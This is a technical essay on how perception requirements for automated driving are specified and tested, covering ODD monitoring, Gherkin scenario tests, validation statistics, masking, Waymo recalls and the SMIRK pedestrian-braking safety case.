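Some limits of an ODD are easy to monitor, because a map shows a roundabout in advance and a sensor can measure light or rain. Detecting others, such as missing lane markings or damaged road surfaces, requires a camera and therefore another learned model. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, from road markings to types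 of precipitation.

GPT-4o found the right condition in 40% of the images when it received all the conditions in one list. The figure rose to 73% when the researchers split the task among five prompts, each written for an expert on one subject such as weather or signs, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well. Ünal and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for a car to rely on by itself but useful for checking routes in advance, when people can review the results. Current models are probably better, but most of the images showed clear examples in daylight, which would raise any model's score.

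Even a perfect ODD monitor would not detect every situation that is new to the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits of a whole system's ODD do not always match those of the training data. For example, a street can fit an ODD of "city street, daylight, dry" and still be full of carnival costumes that appear nowhere in the data.

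### What happens after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the car responds by doing something safer. According to Ünal and colleagues, an automated driving system outside its ODD should refuse to start or promptly begin a fallback such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means coming to a controlled stop. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors that can also reconfigure the system or reduce its functions. Studies reviewed in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety, so simply switching the manoeuvre on or off is not enough.

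In the braking example, driving more slowly may be enough. If an alarm means the car can rely on detections only up to 20 m instead of 30 m, it can still drive at about 38 km/h, given the time budget of 1.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². If a human is driving, the car can also warn them that emergency braking is unavailable.

False alarms can cause unnecessary stops, which are hazardous in dense traffic. For this reason, Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o to Gemini in a second test on street scenes. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled features, and 82% of its reports were correct, while Gemini found 98% but only 71% of its reports were correct. In the comparison of dangerous misses, false alarms would take up almost two minutes of every hour of driving with the fuzzy monitor and 46 minutes with the neural network.

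Robotaxis have failed on both sides of this trade-off. In November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, so the company temporarily paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Earlier, Waymo had issued a recall after some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into motorway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

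## What does a passed driving scenario show about the perception model?

Engineers also test the finished car in driving scenarios. In *Scenario description vs expected behavior description*, Lauer presented a case study at CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company, that combined usage scenarios with driving scenarios. Lauer wrote system-level requirements for an automated driving function in Gherkin and used simulation to check whether the function met them. The driving scenarios used a standard format called OpenSCENARIO and ran in a program called esmini. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) explains that OpenSCENARIO describes the traffic participants and environmental conditions, while a companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road.

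For the braking function, an illustrative test of this kind could read:

```gherkin
Scenario: Pedestrian crosses from the right
  Given the driving scenario "pedestrian crossing" with the car at 50 km/h
  When the pedestrian steps into the lane 30 m ahead
  Then the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian
  And the car has not braked before the pedestrian left the kerb
```

The step definition for the first line loads the OpenSCENARIO file and sets the speed. The step definitions for the last two lines read the recorded positions and speeds. One text can control many runs because a program can vary the numbers. ASAM, the organisation that publishes OpenSCENARIO, describes this for a lane-keeping system in *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, where road curvature is one of the varied parameters.

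CARIAD's *Enhancing automated driving safety with innovative testing methods* (2025) goes further towards everyday wording with stiEF, a language that turns descriptions such as "braking at a red light" into simulations. The company reports better cooperation between developers and testers but gives no figures on faults found.

Both *Then* lines in the example are about the car's movement, not the object list, so the test can pass whatever the perception model reported, or even if the model never ran.

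### What the car's software receives

A scenario player calculates where every road user is at each moment. The simplest way to connect a driving function is to pass it these true positions as an object list, which saves the work of drawing images. The planner then learns about the pedestrian from the simulator, and the test does not involve the perception model at all. Three other set-ups are possible:

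| Input to the car's software | Does the perception model run? | What a pass can cover |
|---|---|---|
| True object list | No | Planning and control |
| True object list with errors from a perception error model | No | Planning and control, given those errors |
| Images or point clouds drawn by a simulator | Yes | The whole chain, for scenes as the simulator draws them |
| Real sensors on a test track | Yes | The whole chain, for the dummy, light and weather of that day |

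The same Gherkin text can run in all four set-ups, and Cucumber would report the same success each time. A test report therefore has to specify the input as well as the scenario.

### What a series of passes proves

Even if the perception model runs on rendered images and the car stops, this proves only that the car can stop in one concrete scenario. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk on the road, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Scenario tests measure the risk in single scenarios, and engineers need statistics to estimate the average risk from those results.

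The lidar study's formula for minimum sample size also applies to vehicle tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, testers need 2,995 independent, randomly chosen encounters without a failure, or roughly 3 divided by that failure rate. If the car fails in one encounter, they need about 4,700 in total.

Testing for unnecessary braking requires a similar calculation. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If humans cause one such collision per million kilometres (an illustrative figure), the car has to drive about three million kilometres without braking unnecessarily to show that it meets this limit. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this effort and found none that could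 fully replace driving on real roads.

The formula requires independent runs, and variants of one logical scenario are not independent. Suppose a team runs 3,000 tests with 30 different pedestrian figures, each at 100 combinations of speed and distance. If the model recognises a figure at 30 m, it will probably recognise the same figure at 31 m. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth as

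n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per figure and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59 independent ones. Without any failures, they show a failure rate below 5% instead of below 0.1%.

Runs must also represent real traffic. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall probability of failure as a weighted sum:

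θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

Here θᵢ is the probability of failure within logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to this scenario. A team that has tested every logical scenario but does not know the shares cannot calculate θ. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject coverage as a measure of the remaining risk. The shares also change over time, for example with new roads and roadworks.

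### Coverage of speeds and coverage of coats

The pedestrian crossing described at the start had four parameters (car speed, pedestrian speed, distance and lane width), which yielded 1,782 concrete scenarios. A simulator can run all of them at noon with the same figure in the same light coat. The report would show full coverage of the parameters, although the perception model had been tested on only one pedestrian.

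Appearance can also become a parameter, but this greatly increases the number of scenarios. Ten outfits, five levels of light, four degrees of occlusion and four kinds of weather make 800 combinations, and combining these with the original parameters gives more than 1.4 million scenarios. Clothing also has no natural scale. A car that stops in time at 50 km/h should also do so at 45 km/h, but tests with a raincoat and a carnival costume don't support a similar inference about other outfits.

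A recent test method depends on this difference. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that third parties examine automated vehicles in something like a driving test. The method assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably also pass cases with similar parameters. A pass on a harder case covers a smaller region of the parameter space. The number of cases a car must pass depends on how many regions are needed to cover the whole space. In the paper's example of a car cutting in, the probability of a hidden failure within a region is even set to zero.

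This assumption is reasonable for braking, because the physics changes gradually with speed and distance, but it is much weaker for perception. When a pedestrian stands a metre further away, many pixels change, and a network can fail to detect the person for reasons that no distance parameter captures. For pedestrians who cross without a crosswalk, Liu and colleagues vary only the initial distance and the pedestrian's speed. They define behavioural safety for a vehicle whose functions are already sufficient, so they do not present this as a perception test. A certificate from such a test therefore depends on a separate check of perception.

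Zhao and colleagues show how to calculate when chosen scenarios find a fault sooner than random driving. Let q be the share of real scenarios in which the fault causes a failure, and d the probability that one chosen test reveals it. After t tests, the chance that the fault is still undiscovered is (1 − q)ᵗ with random scenarios and (1 − d)ᵗ with chosen ones. One of their two cases is a misperception that can occur in many logical scenarios. If dark coats cause a failure in 1 of 1,000 real encounters, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random encounters will miss the fault. If every simulated pedestrian wears a light coat, d is zero and no number of tests will find it. If testers include dark coats and raise d to 2%, 149 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding it.

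Their other case is a fault confined to a single logical scenario. Which method is better then depends on how common that scenario is in real driving. Spreading 10,000 tests evenly over 100 logical scenarios gives the faulty one 100 tests. Random testing would reach it only about once if it makes up 0.01% of real driving, but 2,000 times if it makes up 20%.

Results from simulated images also have to hold on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in both settings before relying on a simulator. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the confidence here is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Even a simulator that passes may produce different failures at a similar rate. When failures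 are very rare, a small sample from the road will usually contain none, leaving little to compare.

### When the rest of the car hides the error

A vehicle can pass a scenario although its perception model has violated its own requirement, because another part of the system makes up for the error. This is called masking. Four illustrative runs of the braking example show how it happens. The car travels at 50 km/h, the pedestrian appears 30 m ahead, and the budget is 0.6 seconds for perception, 0.2 for planning and 0.4 for the brakes:

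| Run | Pedestrian in the object list after | Brake request after | Full braking after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 s | Collision at 24 km/h |
| B | 0.6 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 s | Collision at 24 km/h |
| C | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | Collision at 24 km/h |
| D | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | Stops in time |

Perception is too slow in run A, planning in run B and the brakes in run C, but the car's movement is identical in all three. In run D, perception is as slow as in run A, but the car passes because the planner and the brakes are faster than they have to be. If the maker later installs brakes that take the full 0.4 seconds they are allowed, the same perception model will cause a collision.

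A car can pass an easy scenario with even worse perception. If the pedestrian is 45 m ahead instead of 30 m, perception can take up to 1.7 seconds and the car still stops. The car may also pass because a second sensor detects what the camera missed, or because it happens to be driving slowly behind another vehicle, as in the simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues.

Engineers can reduce masking by recording the messages between the modules and checking each against its own limit in the same run. The scenario then tests both the whole vehicle and the perception requirement. This works only where such messages exist and the true scene is known.

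Waymo's recall reports show how much the causes of failure can differ on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety agency, says cars may have entered motorway construction zones at speed because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect on flooded roads in which the car could detect a lane that might be impassable and then slow down without stopping, so better detection alone would not have fixed it.

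### Do detection scores predict driving?

Even if a pass reveals little about perception, perception scores might still reveal something about driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. Each was tested on the same 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. The tracking software, planner and controller stayed the same, so differences in driving came from the detectors, apart from chance.

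The researchers then calculated how closely several scores for the recorded detections matched two results: CARLA's driving score, which combines the completed share of the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and the number of collisions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match (the signs are omitted):

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
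|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement error | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement error | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary detection scores predicted driving performance well. The best predictor was the nuScenes Detection Score, which counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true one, and also accounts for errors in size, heading and speed. The version of average precision used here requires 70% overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and a small position error can prevent that for an object as small as a pedestrian.

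The two displacement errors are planner-centred. They compare the path the planner chooses from the detected objects with the path it would choose from the true ones, either along the whole path or only at its end. They were worse at predicting driving, especially collisions, even though they ignore errors that do not affect the planner. This may be because they average over all frames, so many small, harmless deviations can outweigh one missed car. They also treat a path that is too cautious the same as one that is too bold.

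The exact ranking is uncertain because the study tested only 16 detectors, and two versions of the same detector are not fully independent. Even with 16 independent points, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.95. The half-trained versions also widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, itself a neural network, and note that another planner might depend on different features of the objects. They recommend detection scores for rough comparisons. Computing these scores takes about four minutes per detector, instead of three days of simulated driving.

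Later results show that detection scores and driving safety can diverge when engineers change a single system. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, SparseDrive collided less often even though its general detection score fell. A correlation across many detectors therefore does not guarantee that an update that raises one system's score will make the vehicle drive more safely.

Weighting errors by how dangerous they are is a compromise between the two kinds of score. When Schreier and colleagues gave near objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighted version gives higher scores to defensive cars that complete less of the route.

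*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) takes more into account. Its metric predicts movements over slightly more than the car's braking time, which would be 1.9 seconds in the braking example. If a missed object would come closer than a calculated safety distance in that time, the metric estimates the impact speed and multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious ones and 0 for a probable death. A model that finds 19 of 20 objects can therefore score zero if the twentieth is a pedestrian in front of the car. The multipliers are a matter of judgement, and Schreier and colleagues did not include this metric in their comparison, so their experiment does not show whether it is a better predictor of driving.

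### Stopped school buses

In Texas and other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals while children get on or off. As a usage scenario, the rule is short:

```gherkin
Scenario: School bus with active stop signals
  Given a school bus has stopped with red lights flashing or its stop arm out
  When the car approaches the bus
  Then the car stops
  And it stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is back in
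```

Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule repeatedly. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district was in effect asking for a narrower ODD, which would have helped whatever the cause of the incidents was.

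In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could move on while the bus's signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

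According to this account, the defect lay in prediction and in the order of priorities, so higher recall for school buses would not have prevented it. A scenario test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed, because only the last line of the Gherkin text covers what went wrong. Even with that line, the test would have had to reproduce the circumstances in which the car appeared to be in the way to catch the defect.

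Waymo validated a correction and installed it in all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published before it had determined a probable cause. A test of the driving software alone would not have covered the assistant's answer.

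In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency has not yet determined what caused the incidents, but it found that most of them happened after the correction was in place. That does not mean the rate went up, because the period after the correction may be much longer than the two or three months before it. But the successful validation in autumn 2025 evidently did not show that the cars would obey the rule on the road.

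### When one network does the driving

Some driving systems use a single end-to-end network that maps sensor data directly to a path or to steering and acceleration. Such a network has no object list, so the first column of times in the table of four runs would be empty, and engineers could not distinguish run A from run B. They also cannot set a target for recall or limit consecutive misses unless the network produces an object list as well, and even then its path may not depend on that list.

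Scenarios for the whole vehicle therefore matter more. The rule "stop for a pedestrian in the lane" still applies, but engineers can only check it by watching what the car does. Simulators can no longer bypass perception by supplying a true object list, so every test includes the network's vision and its results depend on how realistic the sensor data are. Testers can still change one feature at a time in generated images, as in *SeFaR*, to see whether a different coat changes the response.

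Recorded drives are a weaker substitute for such tests because a small steering error doesn't change the next image, as it would on the road. Schreier and colleagues cite earlier studies in the CARLA and nuPlan simulators that found little or no correlation between a driving agent's prediction accuracy on recorded data and how well it drives. One study of a lane-keeping network concluded that tests on recordings cannot replace driving tests, although a later replication found a closer relationship between the two.

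Liu and colleagues designed their method for this situation, so it treats the vehicle as a black box. They consider predetermined scenarios insufficient for networks that can fail even in routine driving. Their second test therefore places the car in simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate. Dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers are rare, so the simulator makes them more frequent and gives less weight to the runs that contain them. If a certain cut-in happens 100 times as often as in real traffic, a crash that follows from it counts as one hundredth of a crash. If the traffic model is accurate, this solves the problem of the unknown shares Opᵢ for other drivers' behaviour, but not for coats and low sun. The method also assumes that the vehicle's perception is sufficient, which nobody can establish separately for an end-to-end network.

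### Scenario tests for approval

Regulators also assess the vehicle by its outward behaviour. EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs how fully automated vehicles obtain approval for uses such as shuttle services in a fixed area and automated parking. According to Régnier and colleagues, it sets requirements for driving in normal traffic, in critical situations, at the limits of the ODD and after a system failure. The assessment starts with the scenarios most relevant to the ODD. The regulation also provides a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. The United Nations guidelines combine tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads with an audit and in-service monitoring.

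Régnier and colleagues point out that no performance requirement in the EU regulation refers to an AI component. The same scenarios therefore apply to a car with separate modules and to one with an end-to-end network, and the regulation sets no recall target for either. A manufacturer may still have to present evidence about perception, because the regulation also covers functional and operational safety. Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers must report certain occurrences. This reporting matters for faults like the one in Waymo's August software update, which changed how cars behaved around school buses.

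## What would a combined specification for pedestrian emergency braking contain?

The following specification is an illustration with assumed numbers. It covers emergency braking for one pedestrian in daylight and starts, like the project at Kostal, with a usage scenario:

```gherkin
Scenario: Pedestrian crosses on a dry road in daylight
  Given the car drives at 50 km/h on a dry, straight road in daylight
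  And the driver does not brake
  When a pedestrian steps into the car's lane 25 m ahead
  Then the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian
```

### From stopping distance to a number of frames

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m per second. The brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the car at 9 m/s², which is quicker and stronger than in the earlier braking example. The camera takes ten images per second, and perception may use five images, or 0.5 seconds, to establish that someone is there.

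| Phase | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection window | 13.9 × 0.5 | 6.9 m |
| Brake delay | 13.9 × 0.2 | 2.8 m |
| Braking | 13.9² / (2 × 9) | 10.7 m |
| Total | | 20.4 m |

This leaves 4.6 m, or a third of a second of driving, for computing time, planning and errors in the reported distance. If the pedestrian stepped out 20 m ahead, a car that used the whole window could not stop in time, so the *Then* line would have to limit the impact speed instead.

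A controller that brakes fully after a single detection would also brake for every phantom that appears in one image. Suppose it waits until three of the last five object lists contain the pedestrian. The requirement on perception is then:

- **Precondition:** a pedestrian is in the car's lane, at most 25 m ahead, for five consecutive frames.
- **Postcondition:** at least three of the five object lists contain the pedestrian, at most 0.5 m from the true position.

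The specification allows this requirement to fail in 1% of encounters. Whether a network that misses 10% of pedestrians per frame is good enough depends on how its misses are distributed. If they are independent, the probability of at least three misses in five frames is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

and the network passes. If the misses all occur together, so that the network sees one pedestrian in all five frames and another in none, the requirement fails in 10% of encounters. The number of detections the controller waits for then makes no difference:

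| Detections required in five frames | Failures, independent misses | Failures, misses all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |

### Why the assumption about misses decides the result

Waiting for more frames helps if random sensor noise caused the miss, but not if the cause was a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. An engineer who assumes that misses in successive frames are independent would therefore set a recall target of about 90% per frame, while one who expects misses to occur together would need 99%.

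Real networks probably fall in between, but even a few persistent misses can cause most of the failures. Suppose the network never detects 2% of pedestrians, its other misses are independent, and the overall miss rate is still 10%. The requirement then fails in about 2.5% of encounters, and four fifths of these failures involve the people the network never detects. False alarms follow the same pattern, because a poster that looks like a pedestrian can trigger a false detection in all five frames.

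*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the independence assumption unrealistic for detectors that deliver frequent updates. The assumption matters more as the sequence gets longer. In the safety case by Salvi and colleagues, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

The link between single misses and dangerous sequences can also change with the conditions, so *The missing link* (2021) uses a separate formula for each set of conditions. In its example, repeated position errors make the car misjudge the speed of an oncoming vehicle and turn left in front of it. For the pedestrian specification, engineers should therefore count failed windows directly in continuous recordings, separately for each condition, instead of calculating them from per-image recall.

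### Interfaces agreed between teams

The controller's rule requires an object list every 0.1 seconds, in which each entry has a class, a position in metres, a confidence and the time the camera took the image. The list must arrive even when it is empty, so that the planner can tell a clear road from a crashed program. This part of the specification can be written bottom-up from the perception component's existing interface text.

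The people who know what the vehicle needs often work in a different team from those who know what the network can deliver. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for bringing them together, developed in autotech.agil, a German research project with around 40 institutions. The process deals with performance indicators, measurable quantities that show how well a component works while the car is driving.

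One example is a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Working from the top down, safety engineers ask for the probability of a missed detection. The car cannot measure this directly, so perception experts suggest substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. Working from the bottom up, the same experts list what can impair the camera, including direct sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag on the lens, and overheating. They propose further indicators from this list, such as a temperature reading and a flag that shows whether perception is impaired.

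Coordinators combine the proposals in a shared log and remove duplicates. Each indicator needs a description, a range of possible values and a unit, and the experts add how uncertain it is. System architects then check whether the vehicle's software and hardware can provide the indicator. If not, the teams have to reconsider it.

The process does not set thresholds, so in the illustrated specification someone still has to decide at what temperature, or at what level of disagreement between networks, the car should stop relying on the camera. The project also did not achieve full traceability, because its documentation tool had text fields for comments but no formal links between requirements and interfaces. Schubert and colleagues found that clear roles and joint workshops helped, but they report this from experience and did not compare the project with others.

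### The specification line by line

The remaining lines cover the ODD, the data, the tests and a monitor. The ODD includes dry roads, speeds up to 50 km/h and daylight of at least 500 lux. The data must include 300 separately recorded encounters with each listed group, such as children, wheelchair users, construction workers and people in dark coats. Every recording must be continuous and last at least one second.

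A monitor that checks the camera's condition cannot detect every missed object. *TRIM* (2026) calls a missed object a silent failure, because planning receives no sign that anything is missing. Its method looks for signs of such failures in simple statistics of a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames, since perception often deteriorates gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades. The study is preliminary and presents the method as an additional signal that takes little computation but cannot assure safety by itself.

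| Line of the specification | Origin | Check | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops for a pedestrian 25 m ahead | Top-down | Simulation with rendered images; track tests with a dummy | The pedestrian's appearance |
| The car does not brake when its lane is clear | Top-down | Simulation and long road tests | Which objects might fool the network |
| Three detections in five frames, within 0.5 m | Top-down, calculated from the controller and brakes | Continuous recordings with known positions | Which images show a pedestrian |
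| Object list every 0.1 s, with class, position, confidence and time | Bottom-up text | Ordinary software tests | Whether the list is correct |
| Dry road, at least 500 lux, up to 50 km/h | Top-down; test results may narrow it | Rain, light and speed sensors | Everything else in the camera's view |
| 300 encounters in each listed group | Data | Counting program; second annotator | Groups nobody listed |
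| At most 1% failed encounters in each group | Top-down limit; groups from the data | Tests on recordings kept out of training | Which people the network misses |
| Warning when the camera is impaired | Bottom-up text | Tests with a dirty lens, glare and heat | Misses with a clean, cool camera |
| The step from pixels to "pedestrian" | Data, through training | Only through the tests above | The rule itself |

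Engineers can check the calculated requirement before they train a network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method for building safety cases for learned components, recommends expert review and simulation. The simulated system contains a stand-in for the network that meets the proposed requirements. For emergency braking, the stand-in could miss the pedestrian in the first two frames, then report them 0.5 m too far away in the next three. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian, the requirement is too weak, or the controller or brakes are at fault.

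The 1% limit is still a choice. Ideally, it would follow from an acceptable collision rate and from how often pedestrians step in front of the car without the driver braking. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, outlines such a derivation for stop signs. It starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and accounts for the frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The document explains which factors matter but does not show the arithmetic behind the 95%.

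### How SMIRK specified the same function

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK is open-source software that runs only in a simulator. Its radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects objects that look too different from the training data. If the object passes both checks and a set of plausibility rules, the car brakes.

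The safety case follows the six stages of AMLAS, which cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and together produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into a requirement that the network identify pedestrians (the "if") and a requirement that the system reject objects unlike those in the training data (the "only if"). They considered unnecessary braking especially hard to control, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract braking that the system has started.

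The ODD is very narrow. It allows a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line. The main numerical requirements and the results on the final test data were:

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% | Example figure in AMLAS |
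| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% | Inspired by an earlier study |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% | Inspired by an earlier study |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% | Earlier pedestrian-crossing project |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm | Judgement in the same earlier project |
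| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | At most 51.6 ms per image | Effect of reaction time on braking distance |

Few of these limits were calculated from what the car needs. AMLAS gives 93% only as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted it and then checked in a feasibility study and system tests that it suited SMIRK. They took the four-second warning time from an existing system and confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. They settled on the minimum overlap of 0.5 between the reported and true boxes through discussion.

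The earlier pedestrian-crossing project shows that a derived limit may not follow from its stated assumptions. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required reliable detection from 50 m because they estimated that a car at 60 km/h needs about that distance to stop comfortably. They assumed that the car loses 20 km/h per second, but steady braking at that rate takes only 25 m. The car would cover 50 m in the same three seconds if it did not slow down at all, so the published distance includes a large reserve.

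Gauerhof and colleagues also allowed no more than one miss in five frames, because the next component ignored changes that lasted a single frame. Five frames lasted a sixth of a second with their camera, which took 30 images per second, but they last half a second with SMIRK's, which takes ten. At 70 km/h, the car travels 3.2 m in a sixth of a second and 9.7 m in half a second. A frame count is therefore meaningful only together with the frame rate and the controller that uses the frames.

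### What SMIRK's tests reveal about persistent misses

Borg and colleagues generated their images with eight pedestrian figures and reserved three for the final test: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. They examined the whole test set and eight slices of it, including near, far, walking and running pedestrians, as well as men, women and children. For pedestrians partly outside the image, recall was only 78%. The requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance" had no numerical limit of its own.

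In the published counts, misses clearly occurred together, even in a simulator with constant weather and a single pedestrian. Without the anomaly detector, the network missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame windows would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

The anomaly detector reduced false detections enough to meet the limit but raised the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 were in images of the construction worker. The detector had been trained on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual clothes, so it probably treated the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. According to the published counts, the complete system missed the construction worker in about 9% of images within 50 m, which exceeds the 7% limit on misses,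 although the average over all three pedestrian figures meets it.

SMIRK's rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes such errors worse. Once the detector rejects an object, the system ignores it in all later frames. A single wrong rejection can therefore make the system ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, and in that case waiting for more frames does not help.

The anomaly detector also raised the share of windows with two or more misses from 0.13% to 2.3%. This is within the 3% limit used in the tests but more than twice the 1% limit in the written requirement. The system was nevertheless verified as meeting all requirements.

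For the vehicle tests, Borg and colleagues wrote Given-When-Then test cases. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of parameter values so that every pair of values was covered. SMIRK began braking in all 25, and it did not brake unnecessarily in 13 further scenarios with cones, cubes and similar shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards the car, which was initially travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. Both tests passed because their *Then* line required SMIRK only to start braking. Both would have failed with the *Then* line of the illustrated specification, and engineers would have had to determine whether the collisions were avoidable.

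### What changes after a failed vehicle test

The failed joint run at Kostal led to the correction of a signal value in a test. Suppose now that the car in the illustrated specification hits a pedestrian in a dark coat during a simulation with rendered images. There may be no wrong value in any document. Engineers first compare the recorded object lists with the true scene:

| What the recording shows | Likely problem | What changes |
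|---|---|---|
| At least three correct detections in the first five frames | Time budget, controller or brakes | The faulty part, or the perception target |
| Fewer than three, mainly with dark coats | Network | Training data, then the network |
| Fewer than three, with a badly drawn pedestrian | Simulator | The test |

In the first case, the network has met its requirement. If the brakes actually take 0.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.2, the car needs another 4.2 m to stop and has almost no reserve left. Engineers can replace the brakes, limit the speed or shorten the detection window. A three-frame window, for example, would require the controller to brake after fewer detections or perception to be right every time.

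In the second case, the team records more encounters with people in dark coats, adds some of them to the training data and retrains the network. It then has to repeat the tests for all groups. AMLAS also requires verification data that was not used in development, so once the team has trained on the failed scene, it needs new encounters to show that the problem is gone.

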